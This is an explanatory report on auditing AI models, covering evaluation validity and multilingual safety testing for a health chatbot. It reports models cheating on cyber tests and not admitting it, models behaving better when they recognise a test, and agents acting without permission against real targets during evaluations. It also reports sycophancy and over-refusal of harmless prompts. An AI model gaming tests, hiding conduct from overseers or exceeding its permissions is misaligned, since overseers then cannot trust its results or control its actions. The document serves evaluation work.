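Test questions sometimes appear in a model's training data, so the model can repeat an answer instead of working it out. Amin Karbasi, chief AI scientist at Cisco, told Axios that if every model scores 95%, companies may be training on the benchmark. Such scores could also mean that the models have mastered the material. Testers can check by writing new questions of the same difficulty. A fall from 95% to 70% on the new set suggests that the model memorised answers, and the new score is the one to report.

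Weak elicitation makes a model look less able than it is. The usual sign is a score that is still rising when the team runs out of attempts or computing time, or that jumps when the model gets a better tool. The team should allow more attempts and computing time until the score levels off, and if it never does, report the result as a lower limit on the model's ability. The developer's setup instructions also help, because its engineers know how to get good work from the model.

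Cheating is a common cause of poor construct validity. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes cyber tasks in which a model must find a hidden string of characters by legitimate hacking. Every model AISI examined sometimes tried to break the rules, for example by searching the internet for the solution or probing the test software. In one task that a configuration error had made impossible, the model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own systems.

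When asked about their conduct, models did not reliably admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. There was often nothing about it in their written reasoning. AISI uses an automated monitor and also reads transcripts by hand for its published capability results. An auditor should budget for this reading, starting with transcripts of unexpected successes. Subject experts can also judge whether an honest solution would require the ability in question.

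Developers often keep changing a model while outsiders test it. METR (2026) published observations of Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, but it had made them in September on a snapshot that a later report calls "Model 3 Early". Testing an early snapshot can still reveal a serious danger, but the released model may be more capable or behave differently. Testers can run the same small set of requests on both versions and look for differences larger than those between repeated runs of one version. If they find any, they should repeat the important tests on the released model or limit their conclusion to the earlier version.

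Testers with too little time may report wide uncertainty intervals, leave transcripts unread or run some tasks only once. Some testers told Axios that they now get days instead of weeks, and that they share a single rate-limited connection with other testers. Ten four-hour attempts at each of 40 tasks take 1,600 hours of running time, or more than 13 days without a pause if the developer allows five runs at once. A testing team should build and rehearse its tests before access begins, run the most important ones first and list what it left out.

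A model may also recognise a test and behave better than it would for the public. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko describes an experiment in which Transluce gave models the same tasks but changed the user's apparent identity. The models tended to be more cautious and to reason at greater length when the user appeared to work for an AI company. The effects were small on average, so the experiment does not suggest that most test results are worthless. But the behaviour is harder to detect in newer models, which no longer mentioned the user's identity in their reasoning as older models sometimes did.

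An auditor can check whether a model recognises tests by running each task in two forms, one that resembles an examination and one that resembles ordinary work. A clear difference in behaviour suggests that it does, but finding no difference is weaker evidence that it doesn't, because the model may have recognised both forms as tests. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who audits AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need to sample a model when it doesn't think they are looking. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objected that sampling real interactions does not anticipate new problems. An auditor needs both samples of real use and tests that anticipate new problems, and can gather many of the samples only after release.

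Testing methods may improve more slowly than the models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

### Whether release is the right checkpoint

Even a perfect test just before release would come too late to prevent some harms. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that a powerful AI model can endanger the public while it is still inside the company. Thieves may steal the weights, employees may secretly misuse the model, and an AI agent may pursue goals that nobody intended. METR contrasts this with products such as cars and toys, for which release is a sensible checkpoint because they mainly endanger their users. It therefore wants AI companies to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread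 internal use at the latest, forecast future models' capabilities, and secure the weights early.

Two incidents in 2026 supported the concern about agents. In one, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during safety testing. In the other, AISI ran one cyber challenge 122 times across several models, and in 10 runs an agent acted without permission against real people or organisations on the internet. AISI catalogued 19 such actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, said that release was no longer the important barrier, because a capable model with bad aims could already cause harm during training or internal tests.

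But both incidents happened during tests, so testing earlier would not have prevented them by itself. The test environment has to be secure first. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says that the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident. It tightened internet access, began monitoring runs as they happened and reconsidered how it designs evaluations before it resumed most of the work.

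METR considers tests before release insufficient but probably necessary, because they can prevent outsiders from using a model for cybercrime or to spread knowledge of weapons. Release can also expand a product's users from a few thousand employees to many millions of people, including the teenagers in the school district. The UK government says developers use AISI's findings to strengthen their safeguards.

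There is a stronger case for testing at two checkpoints, with different tests at each. Capability tests don't need finished safeguards, so outsiders could run them before employees use the model widely. Tests of refusals, filters and behaviour towards vulnerable users need the finished product, so they belong just before release, along with a short repeat of the capability tests. Early capability testing would also leave more of the final weeks for testing the product itself. However, companies would have to show outsiders more unfinished models, including some they never release.

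Both checkpoints depend on the developer's cooperation. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026, 12 of which METR produced in partnership with developers. The other three cover models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, which METR tested after release without the companies' involvement. A developer can no longer fix every copy of a model once people have downloaded its weights.

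## How much safety differs between languages

The health ministry's chatbot has to answer patients in two languages, say English and Hausa. Hausa is one of the most widely spoken languages in Africa, but it is a low-resource language, which means developers have little text and few datasets for training and testing models in it. So if testers find no problems in English, they learn little about the answers Hausa speakers will get.

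In 2023, researchers found that GPT-4's safeguards were weaker in low-resource languages than in English. People now use "the language gap" for three problems. In a safety gap, the model understands a harmful request in both languages but complies more often in one of them. In an ability gap, the model reads or writes one language badly, so its answers may be wrong, useless or harmless by accident. In an evidence gap, nobody has tested the model well enough to know whether either of the other gaps exists. Each problem needs its own remedy, since more safety training won't improve a model's ability to read or write a language.

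### Why English safety training may not carry over

Developers first train a model on a huge quantity of text and then on a much smaller set of examples that teach it what to refuse. Translating those examples may not be enough to make the model safe in other languages. *The Language Barrier* (2024) reports that training a model on translated safety data made it less harmful and better at following instructions in high-resource languages, but helped little or not at all in low-resource ones. Safety examples seem to work only in languages the model already handles fairly well.

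The language of the safety examples also matters. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, 2026) compared two copies of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, trained on the same 60,000 ordinary examples in six languages. One copy then received 20,000 more ordinary examples, and the other received 20,000 safety examples in English. The researchers asked both copies harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how much of a medicine would hurt a child. An LLM judge rated the answer from the copy without safety training as more helpful 57.9% of the time in English, but 41.6% on average in four other languages. The English safety examples had made the model less helpful mainly in English. This suggests that the effect of safety training is partly limited to the language of the examples, although the comparison measured helpfulness and not the refusal of harmful requests.

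Uneven tokenisation is another possible cause. The software that divides words into tokens works best for languages common in training data. A word that is one token in English may become many fragments in Khmer or Lao. Each fragment carries less meaning, so the model may fail to connect a dangerous request with the refusals it learned in English.

Some harms are also specific to a place. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviews a case in which one of OpenAI's open models, answering in Hausa, described toxic local products as safe for people. A translated English list of household poisons would probably not include those products. The review also covers evidence that teaching a model a new language can weaken its safeguards, even if all the training examples are harmless. If a contractor improves the chatbot's Hausa, the ministry should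 repeat the safety tests afterwards.

### Twelve languages of South Asia

*IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested ten models in 12 South Asian languages, including Hindi, Tamil, Odia and Nepali. Researchers wrote 500 prompts in English, and native speakers translated them into each language, making 6,000 in all. A quarter of the prompts were harmless. Most of the others concerned subjects such as caste, religion, politics, false health claims and instructions for crimes. GPT-4o labelled each of the 60,000 answers as safe, unsafe, a refusal or ambiguous.

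A model's answers to all 12 language versions of a prompt received the same label only 12.8% of the time. This figure makes the models look less consistent than they are, because a single different label among the 12 counts as disagreement. If a model gave its usual kind of answer in 85% of languages, independently in each, all 12 labels would match for only 0.85¹², or about 14%, of prompts. The individual models' consistency scores ranged from 58% to 85%, which must reflect a less strict measure. Some disagreements are also harmless, such as a refusal in Tamil and a careful answer in Hindi.

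The models both refused harmless prompts and gave unsafe answers. Mistral-7B refused 61.6% of the harmless prompts in Punjabi, and Llama 4 refused 23.2% of them in Telugu. GPT-4o, which was used as the judge, labelled 18.7% of all answers unsafe. The true share may be higher, because a check of 400 answers found that the judge had labelled 33 unsafe answers safe and 15 harmless ones unsafe. About 1% of Grok-3's answers were unsafe, compared with 49.5% for Qwen1.5-7B, a much older and smaller model.

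These figures combine a safety gap with an ability gap. The judge's instructions counted factual errors as unsafe, so a model that knew less in Odia would also have been rated less safe in Odia. The researchers also cut off every answer after 200 tokens. That limit allows fewer words in languages that need more tokens per word, and an unfinished answer can easily look ambiguous.

### Agreeing with the user in 38 languages

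Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a user whether or not the user is right. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (Shah, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured it in six open models across 38 languages and 33 topics, using about 1.1 million test items. Each item had a prompt and two ready-made replies. In one example, a user who plans to evade tax asks the model to agree that taxation is theft. One reply agrees, and the other objects that tax evasion is illegal.

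The models wrote nothing themselves. For each reply of N tokens, the researchers calculated the average log-probability that the model assigned to its tokens:

S = (1/N) Σ log P(token | the prompt and the earlier tokens)

A model counted as sycophantic on an item if the agreeing reply had the higher S. The last group of languages in the table is Assamese, Burmese, Khmer, Lao and Odia, which are almost absent from the usual training examples.

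| Model | 19 high-resource languages | 14 low-resource languages | 5 nearly absent languages | Gap between high-resource and nearly absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1% | 31.5% | 35.2% | 11.1 points |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 42.5% | 45.2% | 18.9 points |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3% | 46.6% | 55.3% | 18.0 points |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | 52.8% | 57.2% | 29.2 points |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0% | 26.9% | 39.2% | 13.1 points |
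| Sarvam-M | 20.5% | 19.5% | 56.8% | 36.4 points |

Shah and colleagues interpret these gaps as a failure of safety training, but weaker ability in these languages could produce similar numbers. A model that couldn't read Khmer would choose between the replies almost at random and pick the agreeing one about half the time. In the five nearly absent languages, every model's rate moved from its high-resource level towards 50%, and three went slightly past it. The gap was also about as large for harmless topics as for dangerous ones, as one would expect if the models understood less. For Qwen 2.5, it was 18.2 points on neutral topics and 19.8 on topics such as crime and drug use. But guessing doesn't explain why several models preferred the agreeing reply more than 70% of the time on dangerous topics in languages such as Khmer and Lao.

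The study also links sycophancy to tokenisation. In general-purpose models such as Mistral and Qwen, languages whose words break into more tokens tended to have higher sycophancy rates. Gemma 3 and Sarvam-M, whose tokenisers handle Indian scripts efficiently, had almost no gap between high-resource and low-resource languages. Shah and colleagues call this causal evidence, but both models also had training aimed at those languages, so the comparison can't separate the tokeniser's effect from that of the training data. The score is also an average per token, so tokenisation could affect the measurement as well as the model.

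### Telling the three gaps apart

The ministry's auditors can tell the gaps apart if they ask harmless and harmful questions on the same subjects in both languages.

| Problem | Results that would point to it |
|---|---|
| Safety gap | The chatbot answers harmless questions equally well in both languages but complies with more harmful requests in Hausa |
| Ability gap | It answers harmless questions worse in Hausa, and many of its "safe" replies to harmful requests are irrelevant or confused |
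| Evidence gap | There are too few good Hausa prompts on the subject to support either conclusion |

Suppose the chatbot complies with 10 of 200 harmful requests in English and 30 of 200 in Hausa, and answers 95% of harmless medical questions correctly in both languages. That is good evidence of a safety gap. If it instead complies with 10 of 200 in each language but answers only 60% of the harmless Hausa questions correctly, the compliance rates may be equal only because it understands Hausa less well. Its safeguards might fail more often in a later version that understands Hausa better.

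Auditors who can get a copy of the model without its safety training can also estimate the effect of that training in each language. Yoon and colleagues compared four larger open models with versions from which they or others had removed most of the tendency to refuse. Both versions of a model should know Thai roughly equally well, so a difference between their answers in Thai comes mainly from the safety training. The researchers checked this assumption on ordinary tasks and found that removing the refusals had affected performance about equally across languages.

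Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, used statistics instead. They collected 1.9 million responses to harmful prompts in ten languages from five families of models: GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek. In their analysis, the probability that model j responds safely to prompt i in language L is

σ(αᵢ[(θⱼ + δⱼL) − (βᵢ + γL + τᵢL)])

The function σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The other symbols have these meanings:

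- θ is the model's general safety, and δ is how much safer or less safe that model is in the language.
- β is the prompt's difficulty in English.
- γ is the difficulty that the language adds to every prompt.
- τ is the extra difficulty of one particular prompt in that language.
- α measures how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones.

With α = 1, θ = 2 and everything else at zero, the model responds safely 88% of the time. If the language adds a difficulty of 1, the figure falls to 73%, and adding a prompt-specific gap of 0.5 lowers it to 62%. Auditors who test only one model can't tell γ from δ, because only the difference between them affects the result. They need other models' results on the same prompts to learn whether the problem is specific to this model or common across models.

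Of the 61 configurations that Zhang and colleagues tested, 22 failed most often in English, including every configuration of Grok and DeepSeek. Grok reversed the usual safety gap, responding unsafely to 22.0% of prompts in English and 12.3% in Bengali, while GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese. The researchers checked whether Grok seemed safer in Bengali only because it didn't understand the requests, but just 2.2% of its safe responses showed signs of incomprehension, far too few to explain the difference.

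The count of 22 configurations exaggerates how common it is for models to fail most often in English, because the 61 configurations came from 16 base models run at different settings. On a second set of prompts, 22 of 53 configurations again failed most often in English, but this group now included eight GPT configurations and fewer Grok ones. A model's worst language therefore depends partly on the prompts. The largest gaps between languages on individual prompts tended to involve physical harms such as theft and weapons, and an average for a whole language would hide these gaps.

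### What "evaluated in 14 languages" can hide

A system card may state that a company evaluated its model in 14 languages with 20,000 examples. The ministry might assume that Hausa accounts for about 1,400 of them. Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026), in *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, warn that the Hausa part of such a collection may be a few hundred machine-translated prompts that one person checked. They examined 21 resources covering Hausa, Swahili or French and judged each language in a dataset separately, which gave 25 parts to assess. They looked for six kinds of gap:

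| Kind of gap | Example |
|---|---|
| Origin of the text | Descriptions of TukaBench imply that Africans wrote its prompts in their own languages, but most began as English text that a machine translated |
| Agreement between labellers | Only 6 of the 25 parts report how far the people labelling that language agreed |
| Access | NaijaOffens advertises 17,150 labelled tweets that its creators never released |
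| Types of harm | Hausa has original data only on hate speech and harassment |
| Reuse | Four Swahili datasets draw on the same pool of tweets |
| Measured quality | In UbuntuGuard, the Hausa policy documents scored 66 for translation quality, below the creators' own threshold of 70, while the Swahili ones scored 93 |

The subject of a test matters as much as its language. Onuoha and colleagues found no original data on self-harm or sexual content in Hausa or Swahili, and not even translated data on self-harm in Hausa. People often talk about suicide indirectly, in idioms that a translated prompt would miss. The ministry's auditors want to know how the chatbot responds to patients in distress, so they would have to write Hausa tests for this themselves. Swahili speakers cannot rely on the joint government test of AI agents that Kenya's institute contributed to for results on these subjects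 either, because its Swahili tasks covered fraud and leaks of private information.

These differences evidently depend on what researchers choose to study, as well as on how much text is available. Swahili has original data on political misinformation, collected around an election, while French has none. Labellers also agreed least in Swahili, not Hausa. Only one person graded each part of each dataset, and the audit may have missed some Hausa resources because its search was not exhaustive.

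The wider research literature has the same bias. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) surveyed nearly 300 publications and found that the gap between English and other languages was growing. Even Chinese received only about a tenth as much attention as English. Around half of the English-only papers never named the language they studied, so readers could mistake a finding about English for one about models in general. Studies that cover many languages can also mislead if they report only an average. For example, a model that gives harmful answers 1% of the time in nine languages and 20% of the time in a tenth averages 2.9%.

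Lemofouet and colleagues narrowed about 1,500 records to 50 relevant studies. They don't give totals by region, but the regional safety tests they name include five for Southeast Asia, three for Africa, two for South Asia and one for Kazakh and Russian. They conclude that African languages remain badly under-represented. The number of tests is weak evidence for this, but their size adds some support. IndicSafe has 500 prompts in each language, while LSR, one of the African tests, has 14. In LSR, refusals fell from about 90% in English to 40% in Hausa, a warning worth following up with a much larger test. The review included only studies written in English, so it may have missed local work.

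### Where the gap has narrowed and where results conflict

Newer commercial models resist some of the attacks that worked in 2023. Onuoha and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Marx and Dunaiski that found that translating a single harmful request into a low-resource language had largely stopped working. Longer conversations still produced harmful answers about 42% to 71% of the time, depending on the model and language. Onuoha and colleagues connect this weakness to the lack of original conversation data in African languages, but they also note that such attacks succeed about as often in English, where data is plentiful. Much of the remaining problem therefore seems to be a general weakness in long conversations.

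Better protection can also make a model less useful. In the comparison by Yoon and colleagues, safety training protected users of Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5 to a similar degree in all six languages, but it reduced helpfulness more outside English. Qwen3 lost less helpfulness in several other languages than in English, apparently because its safeguards engaged less often in those languages. An auditor who saw only that Qwen3 rarely refused harmless questions in Thai might mistake this for good calibration. Refusal counts can also miss the loss of helpfulness. On two of the three sets of questions, the versions with and without safety training refused about equally often and differed mostly in how much useful information they gave.

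Researchers also disagree about how much translation quality matters. Marx and Dunaiski found that it was the main reason for the remaining differences between languages, but Zhang and colleagues found that it explained only about 1% of the variation in prompt-specific gaps. The two studies used different translations and measured different outcomes, so both results could be correct.

These studies also lag behind the products. The newest models that Zhang and colleagues name include Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, and the largest model in the sycophancy study had 24 billion parameters. None of the studies tested Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.2 Astra. If the ministry's chatbot runs on one of those, the published research can suggest what might go wrong in Hausa but not how often. The ministry should ask for Hausa results on the exact version it plans to use, including how many prompts were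 used for each type of harm and where they came from.

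## Building a safety test in another language

If the developer has no Hausa results for the exact version that the ministry plans to use, the ministry's auditors will have to produce them. The quickest way is to translate the English test and let an LLM judge grade the answers, but both shortcuts can give a badly wrong result. A more careful test has eight steps:

1. Choose the variety of the language and the country whose laws apply.
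2. Decide which prompts to translate and which to write anew.
3. Ask native speakers to adapt the prompts.
4. Write the grading rules.
5. Train the annotators, the people who grade the answers.
6. Check the LLM judge against the annotators.
7. Run each prompt several times.
8. Report each language separately.

### A joint exercise in ten languages

In January 2026, government bodies from eight countries and the European Union published a safety test for which they had followed most of these steps. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the institutes newly translated more than 6,000 prompts. The test covered ten languages: English, French, Japanese, Korean, Mandarin, Cantonese, Malay, Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. The prompts covered five categories of harm: privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking, which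 means tricking a model into ignoring its instructions or safeguards.

Singapore's institute ran the prompts on two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. An LLM judge and human annotators labelled each answer as acceptable or unacceptable, and the human label prevailed if they disagreed. On average, 85.1% of one model's answers were acceptable and 73.7% of the other's, but the institutes did not reveal which model was which. Results in other languages were within about 10 to 15 percentage points of those in English. Jailbreaking was the weakest category, where around 50% of answers in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili were acceptable for at least one model.

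On privacy, English scored about 8 points below the best other language for one model and about 14 points below for the other. Comparing English with the best of several languages exaggerates the difference, since one of them is likely to score well by chance. But the annotators also noticed that the English answers often opened with a warning and then gave the private information anyway. Some answers in languages the models handled less well probably counted as acceptable only because they made no sense. The Telugu annotator noted that many "harmless" answers had nothing to do with the question.

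These results are a poor guide to current products. The tests ran in the months up to February 2025 on models that are now old, and the published figures come from a single run in each language. Few people checked each language, and a single annotator graded all the Telugu answers. The models often replied in the wrong language. One answered more than 75% of the Telugu prompts in English, so its Telugu score mostly measures English answers. An English answer about a dose, even a correct one, is a failure for a patient who reads only Hausa.

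### Choosing the variety and the country

The Canadian team translated its prompts into Hong Kong Cantonese, but judged the answers by the laws and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt was meant to test whether a model would help someone infringe the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. Eliot died in 1965, and his copyright in Canada expired at the start of 2016, so a model that refused to supply the poem there would have been needlessly unhelpful. The mistake was about the law, so better wording could not have fixed the prompt. The same request would still be a valid test in the United Kingdom, where copyright lasts for 70 years after an author's death.

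Translation can also change what a prompt tests. One English prompt asked a model to "forge" handwriting, but the Malay version used *menyalin*, which means "copy" and doesn't suggest a crime. In another prompt, the translation changed "Hello" to "Helo". The model then declined to translate it into Spanish because "Helo" is not an English word, a refusal unrelated to safety.

The ministry's auditors should therefore describe the intended user before they write the test. If the ministry is in Nigeria, that user might be an adult in the north who types everyday Hausa, buys medicines under their Nigerian names and is subject to Nigerian law. A test for Hausa speakers in Niger would need different medicine names and emergency contacts. The prompts should also match how the user types. The Farsi prompts in the joint exercise were formal, although Farsi speakers may well write to a chatbot informally.

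### Translating, adapting or writing anew

Translated prompts allow comparison between languages because every version makes the same request. However, they also reflect the harms of the country where they were first written. *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of fraud involving *jeonse*, a Korean system in which tenants pay a large lump-sum deposit. Translating an English list of scams would not produce a prompt about this kind of fraud.

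A middle course is to keep the request but change its setting. Akinode, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *TukaBench*, which translates 100 harmful English prompts into seven African languages, including Hausa. They translated one set faithfully. For another, native speakers added African names, institutions and places before translation. GPT-5.2 complied with 4% of the faithful Hausa prompts and 8% of the adapted ones, according to an LLM judge. In English, its rate rose from 1% on the original prompts to 7% on the adapted ones. Claude Opus 4.8's rate rose from 3% to 6% in Hausa and from 2% to 11% in English.

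Adaptation exposed more failures, but it didn't widen the gap between Hausa and English for either model. The adapted prompts were more detailed than the originals, so they may just be harder. If the auditors adapt the Hausa prompts, they should translate the adapted versions back into English and test those too. Otherwise they might mistake the effect of a harder prompt for the effect of the language.

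Other researchers write prompts directly in the target language. In *Beyond English and Evasion* (Zaghouani, Aldous and Gao, 2026), one native speaker wrote 1,897 Chinese prompts about self-harm and violence, drugs, fraud and satire. The prompts use disguises common on the Chinese internet, such as romanised spellings, characters split into their parts and underground slang, which a translator working from English would not produce. *AlbanianLLMSafety* (Zaghouani, Aldous and Fejzullaj, 2026) has 2,951 prompts in 11 categories. They average under nine tokens because the team wanted them to resemble the short questions people ask.

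Test sets written in the target language, rather than translated into it, also have gaps. The Albanian prompts are all in the standard language, although people often express harmful ideas in dialect or slang. In the Chinese set, 353 of the 500 prompts on self-harm and violence still lack complete labels. Neither team has published results for any model, so these benchmarks can't yet show whether native prompts reveal failures that translated ones miss.

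Choi and colleagues combine native speakers' knowledge with a structure shared across countries. For each of ten countries, they test 25 kinds of harm that are the same everywhere and 25 that are specific to the country. AI models draft candidate prompts, and two native speakers per country choose among them. This is faster than writing every prompt by hand, but the native speakers can choose only from the models' drafts.

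The ministry could divide its test in a similar way. Translated questions about doses would show whether Hausa-speaking patients get worse answers than English-speaking ones. Native speakers would write the prompts about dangerous local remedies and about suicide, for which the audit of Hausa datasets found no existing material.

Auditors should check even professional translations. Zhang and colleagues asked native speakers to rate 945 pairs of prompts from a dataset whose creators described it as natively translated, and the raters found problems in 11% of the pairs. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri replaced 28 of the 720 IndicSafe translations they reviewed. Yoon and colleagues used software to score every translation, then asked native speakers to rate 50 prompts per language for naturalness and fidelity. Software can check the whole set cheaply, but it may miss a fluent sentence with the wrong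 connotation, such as the Malay one about handwriting.

### Grading rules and annotators

Grading rules have to settle borderline cases before annotators start grading. The joint exercise's rules produced some odd results. One answer explained how to make fake videos of a public figure to spread false news, but counted as acceptable because it included a warning. Answers to a question about tracing other people's digital art counted as unacceptable because they lacked a warning, although they gave no harmful instructions. Under the ministry's rules, annotators should grade an answer by what a patient could do with it, whether or not it contains a disclaimer.

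The rules also need to describe what a refusal looks like in the language. In Farsi, the models often explained the problem or suggested a legal alternative without ever saying "I cannot". The LLM judge usually missed these refusals unless they came at the start of the answer.

Labelling answers only "safe" or "unsafe" leaves no category for an answer that misses the point. Akinode and colleagues added the label "deflected" for answers that neither comply nor refuse. *AfriGuard* (2026), another safety benchmark for African languages, grades safety and language quality separately. It also helps a health service to specify the right response, as the Chinese benchmark does by marking each prompt "refuse", "redirect" or "answer". A patient who mentions suicide needs to be directed to help, so a flat refusal would be a failure. The mix of prompts also has to be balanced. On the Chinese benchmark,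 a chatbot that refused everything would match 844 of the 1,544 completed labels, or 55%.

Annotators need practice with the rules. In the joint exercise, four Korean reviewers disagreed substantially on several answers, and some changed their minds on a second reading. The ministry could have all its annotators grade the same 50 answers, discuss the disagreements and revise the rules before the real grading starts. Then two people should grade each answer independently, without seeing the judge's verdict or the name of the model. Some answers need both a native speaker, who can tell whether an idiom refers to suicide, and a clinician, who can decide whether a dose is dangerous.

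### Checking the LLM judge

Auditors will want to use an LLM judge for most of the labelling, particularly if they plan to repeat the test after every update. In the joint exercise, the judge and the human annotators disagreed on 18.9% of the labels in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. The most common cause was an answer that began with a warning and then gave harmful help, which the judge often accepted.

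Judges agree with human graders more in some languages than in others. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), a human annotator graded 185 answers without seeing the judge's labels. On unsafe answers, Cohen's kappa between the annotator and the judge was 0.92 in English and 0.82 in Chinese, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Results for African languages are worse. Akinode and colleagues found that GPT-4.1's labels matched those of native speakers on 80% of answers in Swahili, 70% in Hausa and 57% in Amharic. Newer judges did somewhat better in Hausa, with Gemini 3.5 reaching 76%, but worse in Swahili.

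*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviewed 33 papers and found that 23 compared the LLM judge with human or reference labels in at least one language. Some of those did so only in English, where there was the least reason to doubt the judge. The only sub-Saharan African languages in any of the papers were Maasai, Swahili and Yoruba, so the review offers no evidence about judges in Hausa.

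A model used as a judge may also refuse to give a judgment. In an early experiment for *AfriGuard*, up to 70% of judgments on unsafe prompts in African languages failed or were blocked, even though the researchers had told the models to act as judges. Auditors who drop these cases could lose the most dangerous part of the test, so people should grade them.

Trying several judges is worthwhile because they differ even in English. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that one judge, Haiku, marked most answers in one category as unsafe on the grounds that an AI should not give advice in regulated fields. A judge that applied this rule would fail a health chatbot for doing what the ministry wants.

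### Correcting for the judge's errors

If the auditors know how often the judge is wrong, they can correct its results. Sensitivity is the share of unsafe answers that the judge flags. Specificity is the share of acceptable answers that it correctly passes. The judge's observed rate combines the unsafe answers it catches with its false alarms:

observed = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

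Rearranging this gives the correction:

true rate = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for imperfect medical tests, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to LLM judges. Suppose a judge catches 90% of unsafe answers in English but only 50% in another language:

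| | English | Other language |
|---|---|---|
| True unsafe rate | 11% | 20% |
| Sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Specificity | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Unsafe answers flagged, per 1,000 answers | 99 | 100 |
| False alarms, per 1,000 answers | 18 | 16 |
| Observed unsafe rate | 11.7% | 11.6% |
| Correction | (0.117 − 0.02) / 0.88 = 11% | (0.116 − 0.02) / 0.48 = 20% |

Both languages appear to have an unsafe rate of about 12%, although the chatbot actually gives unsafe answers nearly twice as often in one of them. Correcting both rates with the English error rates would not fix this, because the other language's rate would then be 10.9%. The auditors have to measure the judge's errors in each language.

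The judge in the joint exercise was about this weak in Japanese. In one set of 400 answers from one model, the annotators found 81 unacceptable, and the judge flagged 41 of those and no others. The share of answers rated unacceptable was therefore 10% for the judge and 20% for the annotators. The judge's true accuracy may be even lower than this comparison suggests, because the annotators could see its verdicts while they worked.

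The judge's error rates may also differ between models. The same judge caught 11 of the other model's 30 unacceptable answers. If the institutes had corrected that model's score with the sensitivity from the first model, they would have estimated an unacceptable rate of 5.4% instead of 7.5%. Thirty answers are too few to show a real difference in the judge's error rates, but *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found clear differences of this kind on biology questions. Using one model's error rates to correct another's score could even make the worse model seem better. The ministry should therefore check the judge again whenever the chatbot changes.

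The correction makes the estimate less certain when the judge is weak, because it divides by a small number. Suppose the chatbot gives 2,000 answers in each language and people grade a random 500 in each to measure the judge's errors. The variance formula in Lee and colleagues' paper gives the corrected rate a margin of about 2.3 points either way in English and 5.5 points in the other language. The 500 human grades alone would give margins of about 2.7 and 3.5 points, so using the judge slightly improves the English estimate but makes the other one worse. If the judge proves this weak in Hausa, the auditors should report the human result and use the judge only to look for further failures. The 500 answers must be chosen at random, because people who grade only the answers the judge flagged won't find the failures it missed.

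### Repeating and reporting the test

A chatbot can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a single run can easily miss an occasional dangerous answer. The institutes in the joint exercise repeated some tests in English and Japanese and judged the results consistent enough, but they didn't do this for every language.

The report should give separate results for each language and type of harm. In French, the two models' overall acceptability was within about 1 point of English, but they did 6 to 8 points better on one set of privacy questions and 8 to 10 points worse on jailbreaking. The report should also give separate figures for refusals and deflections (irrelevant answers). Across the models that Akinode and colleagues tested, the average rate of harmful compliance was only slightly higher in six African languages (17.2%) than in English (15.8%). But refusals fell from 78.1%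 in English to 62.7% in the African languages, and deflections rose from 6.1% to 20.1%. Some of the apparent safety in the African languages is therefore probably due to the models being less able in those languages.

For Hausa, the ministry should also publish which variety of the language the test used, how many prompts it had and where they came from, what share of replies were in the wrong language, and the judge's error rates.

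### Choosing languages on a limited budget

Researchers often choose languages for reasons that don't apply to a public service. The institutes in the joint exercise wanted a mix of languages with more and fewer resources, and they needed staff who spoke them fluently. Akinode and colleagues chose languages with more than 10 million speakers each. A ministry should care more about how many of its own patients could come to serious harm.

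Suppose a developer plans to add Yoruba, Igbo and Kanuri but can afford to test only two properly. It expects 300,000 users a month in Yoruba, 200,000 in Igbo and 50,000 in Kanuri. About 5% of Yoruba and Igbo users are likely to ask about doses or a crisis, compared with 30% of Kanuri users, many of whom are expected to live far from a clinic. That makes 15,000 high-risk users in Yoruba, 10,000 in Igbo and 15,000 in Kanuri. Ranking the languages by high-risk users would therefore put Kanuri ahead of Igbo, even though Kanuri has the fewest users overall.

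Earlier tests can help the ministry choose between languages that are otherwise tied. *TukaBench* covers Yoruba and Igbo but not Kanuri, so the ministry knows least about the model's safety in Kanuri and would learn most from testing it. Existing tests are less informative if they used another model or left out medical questions, as most do.

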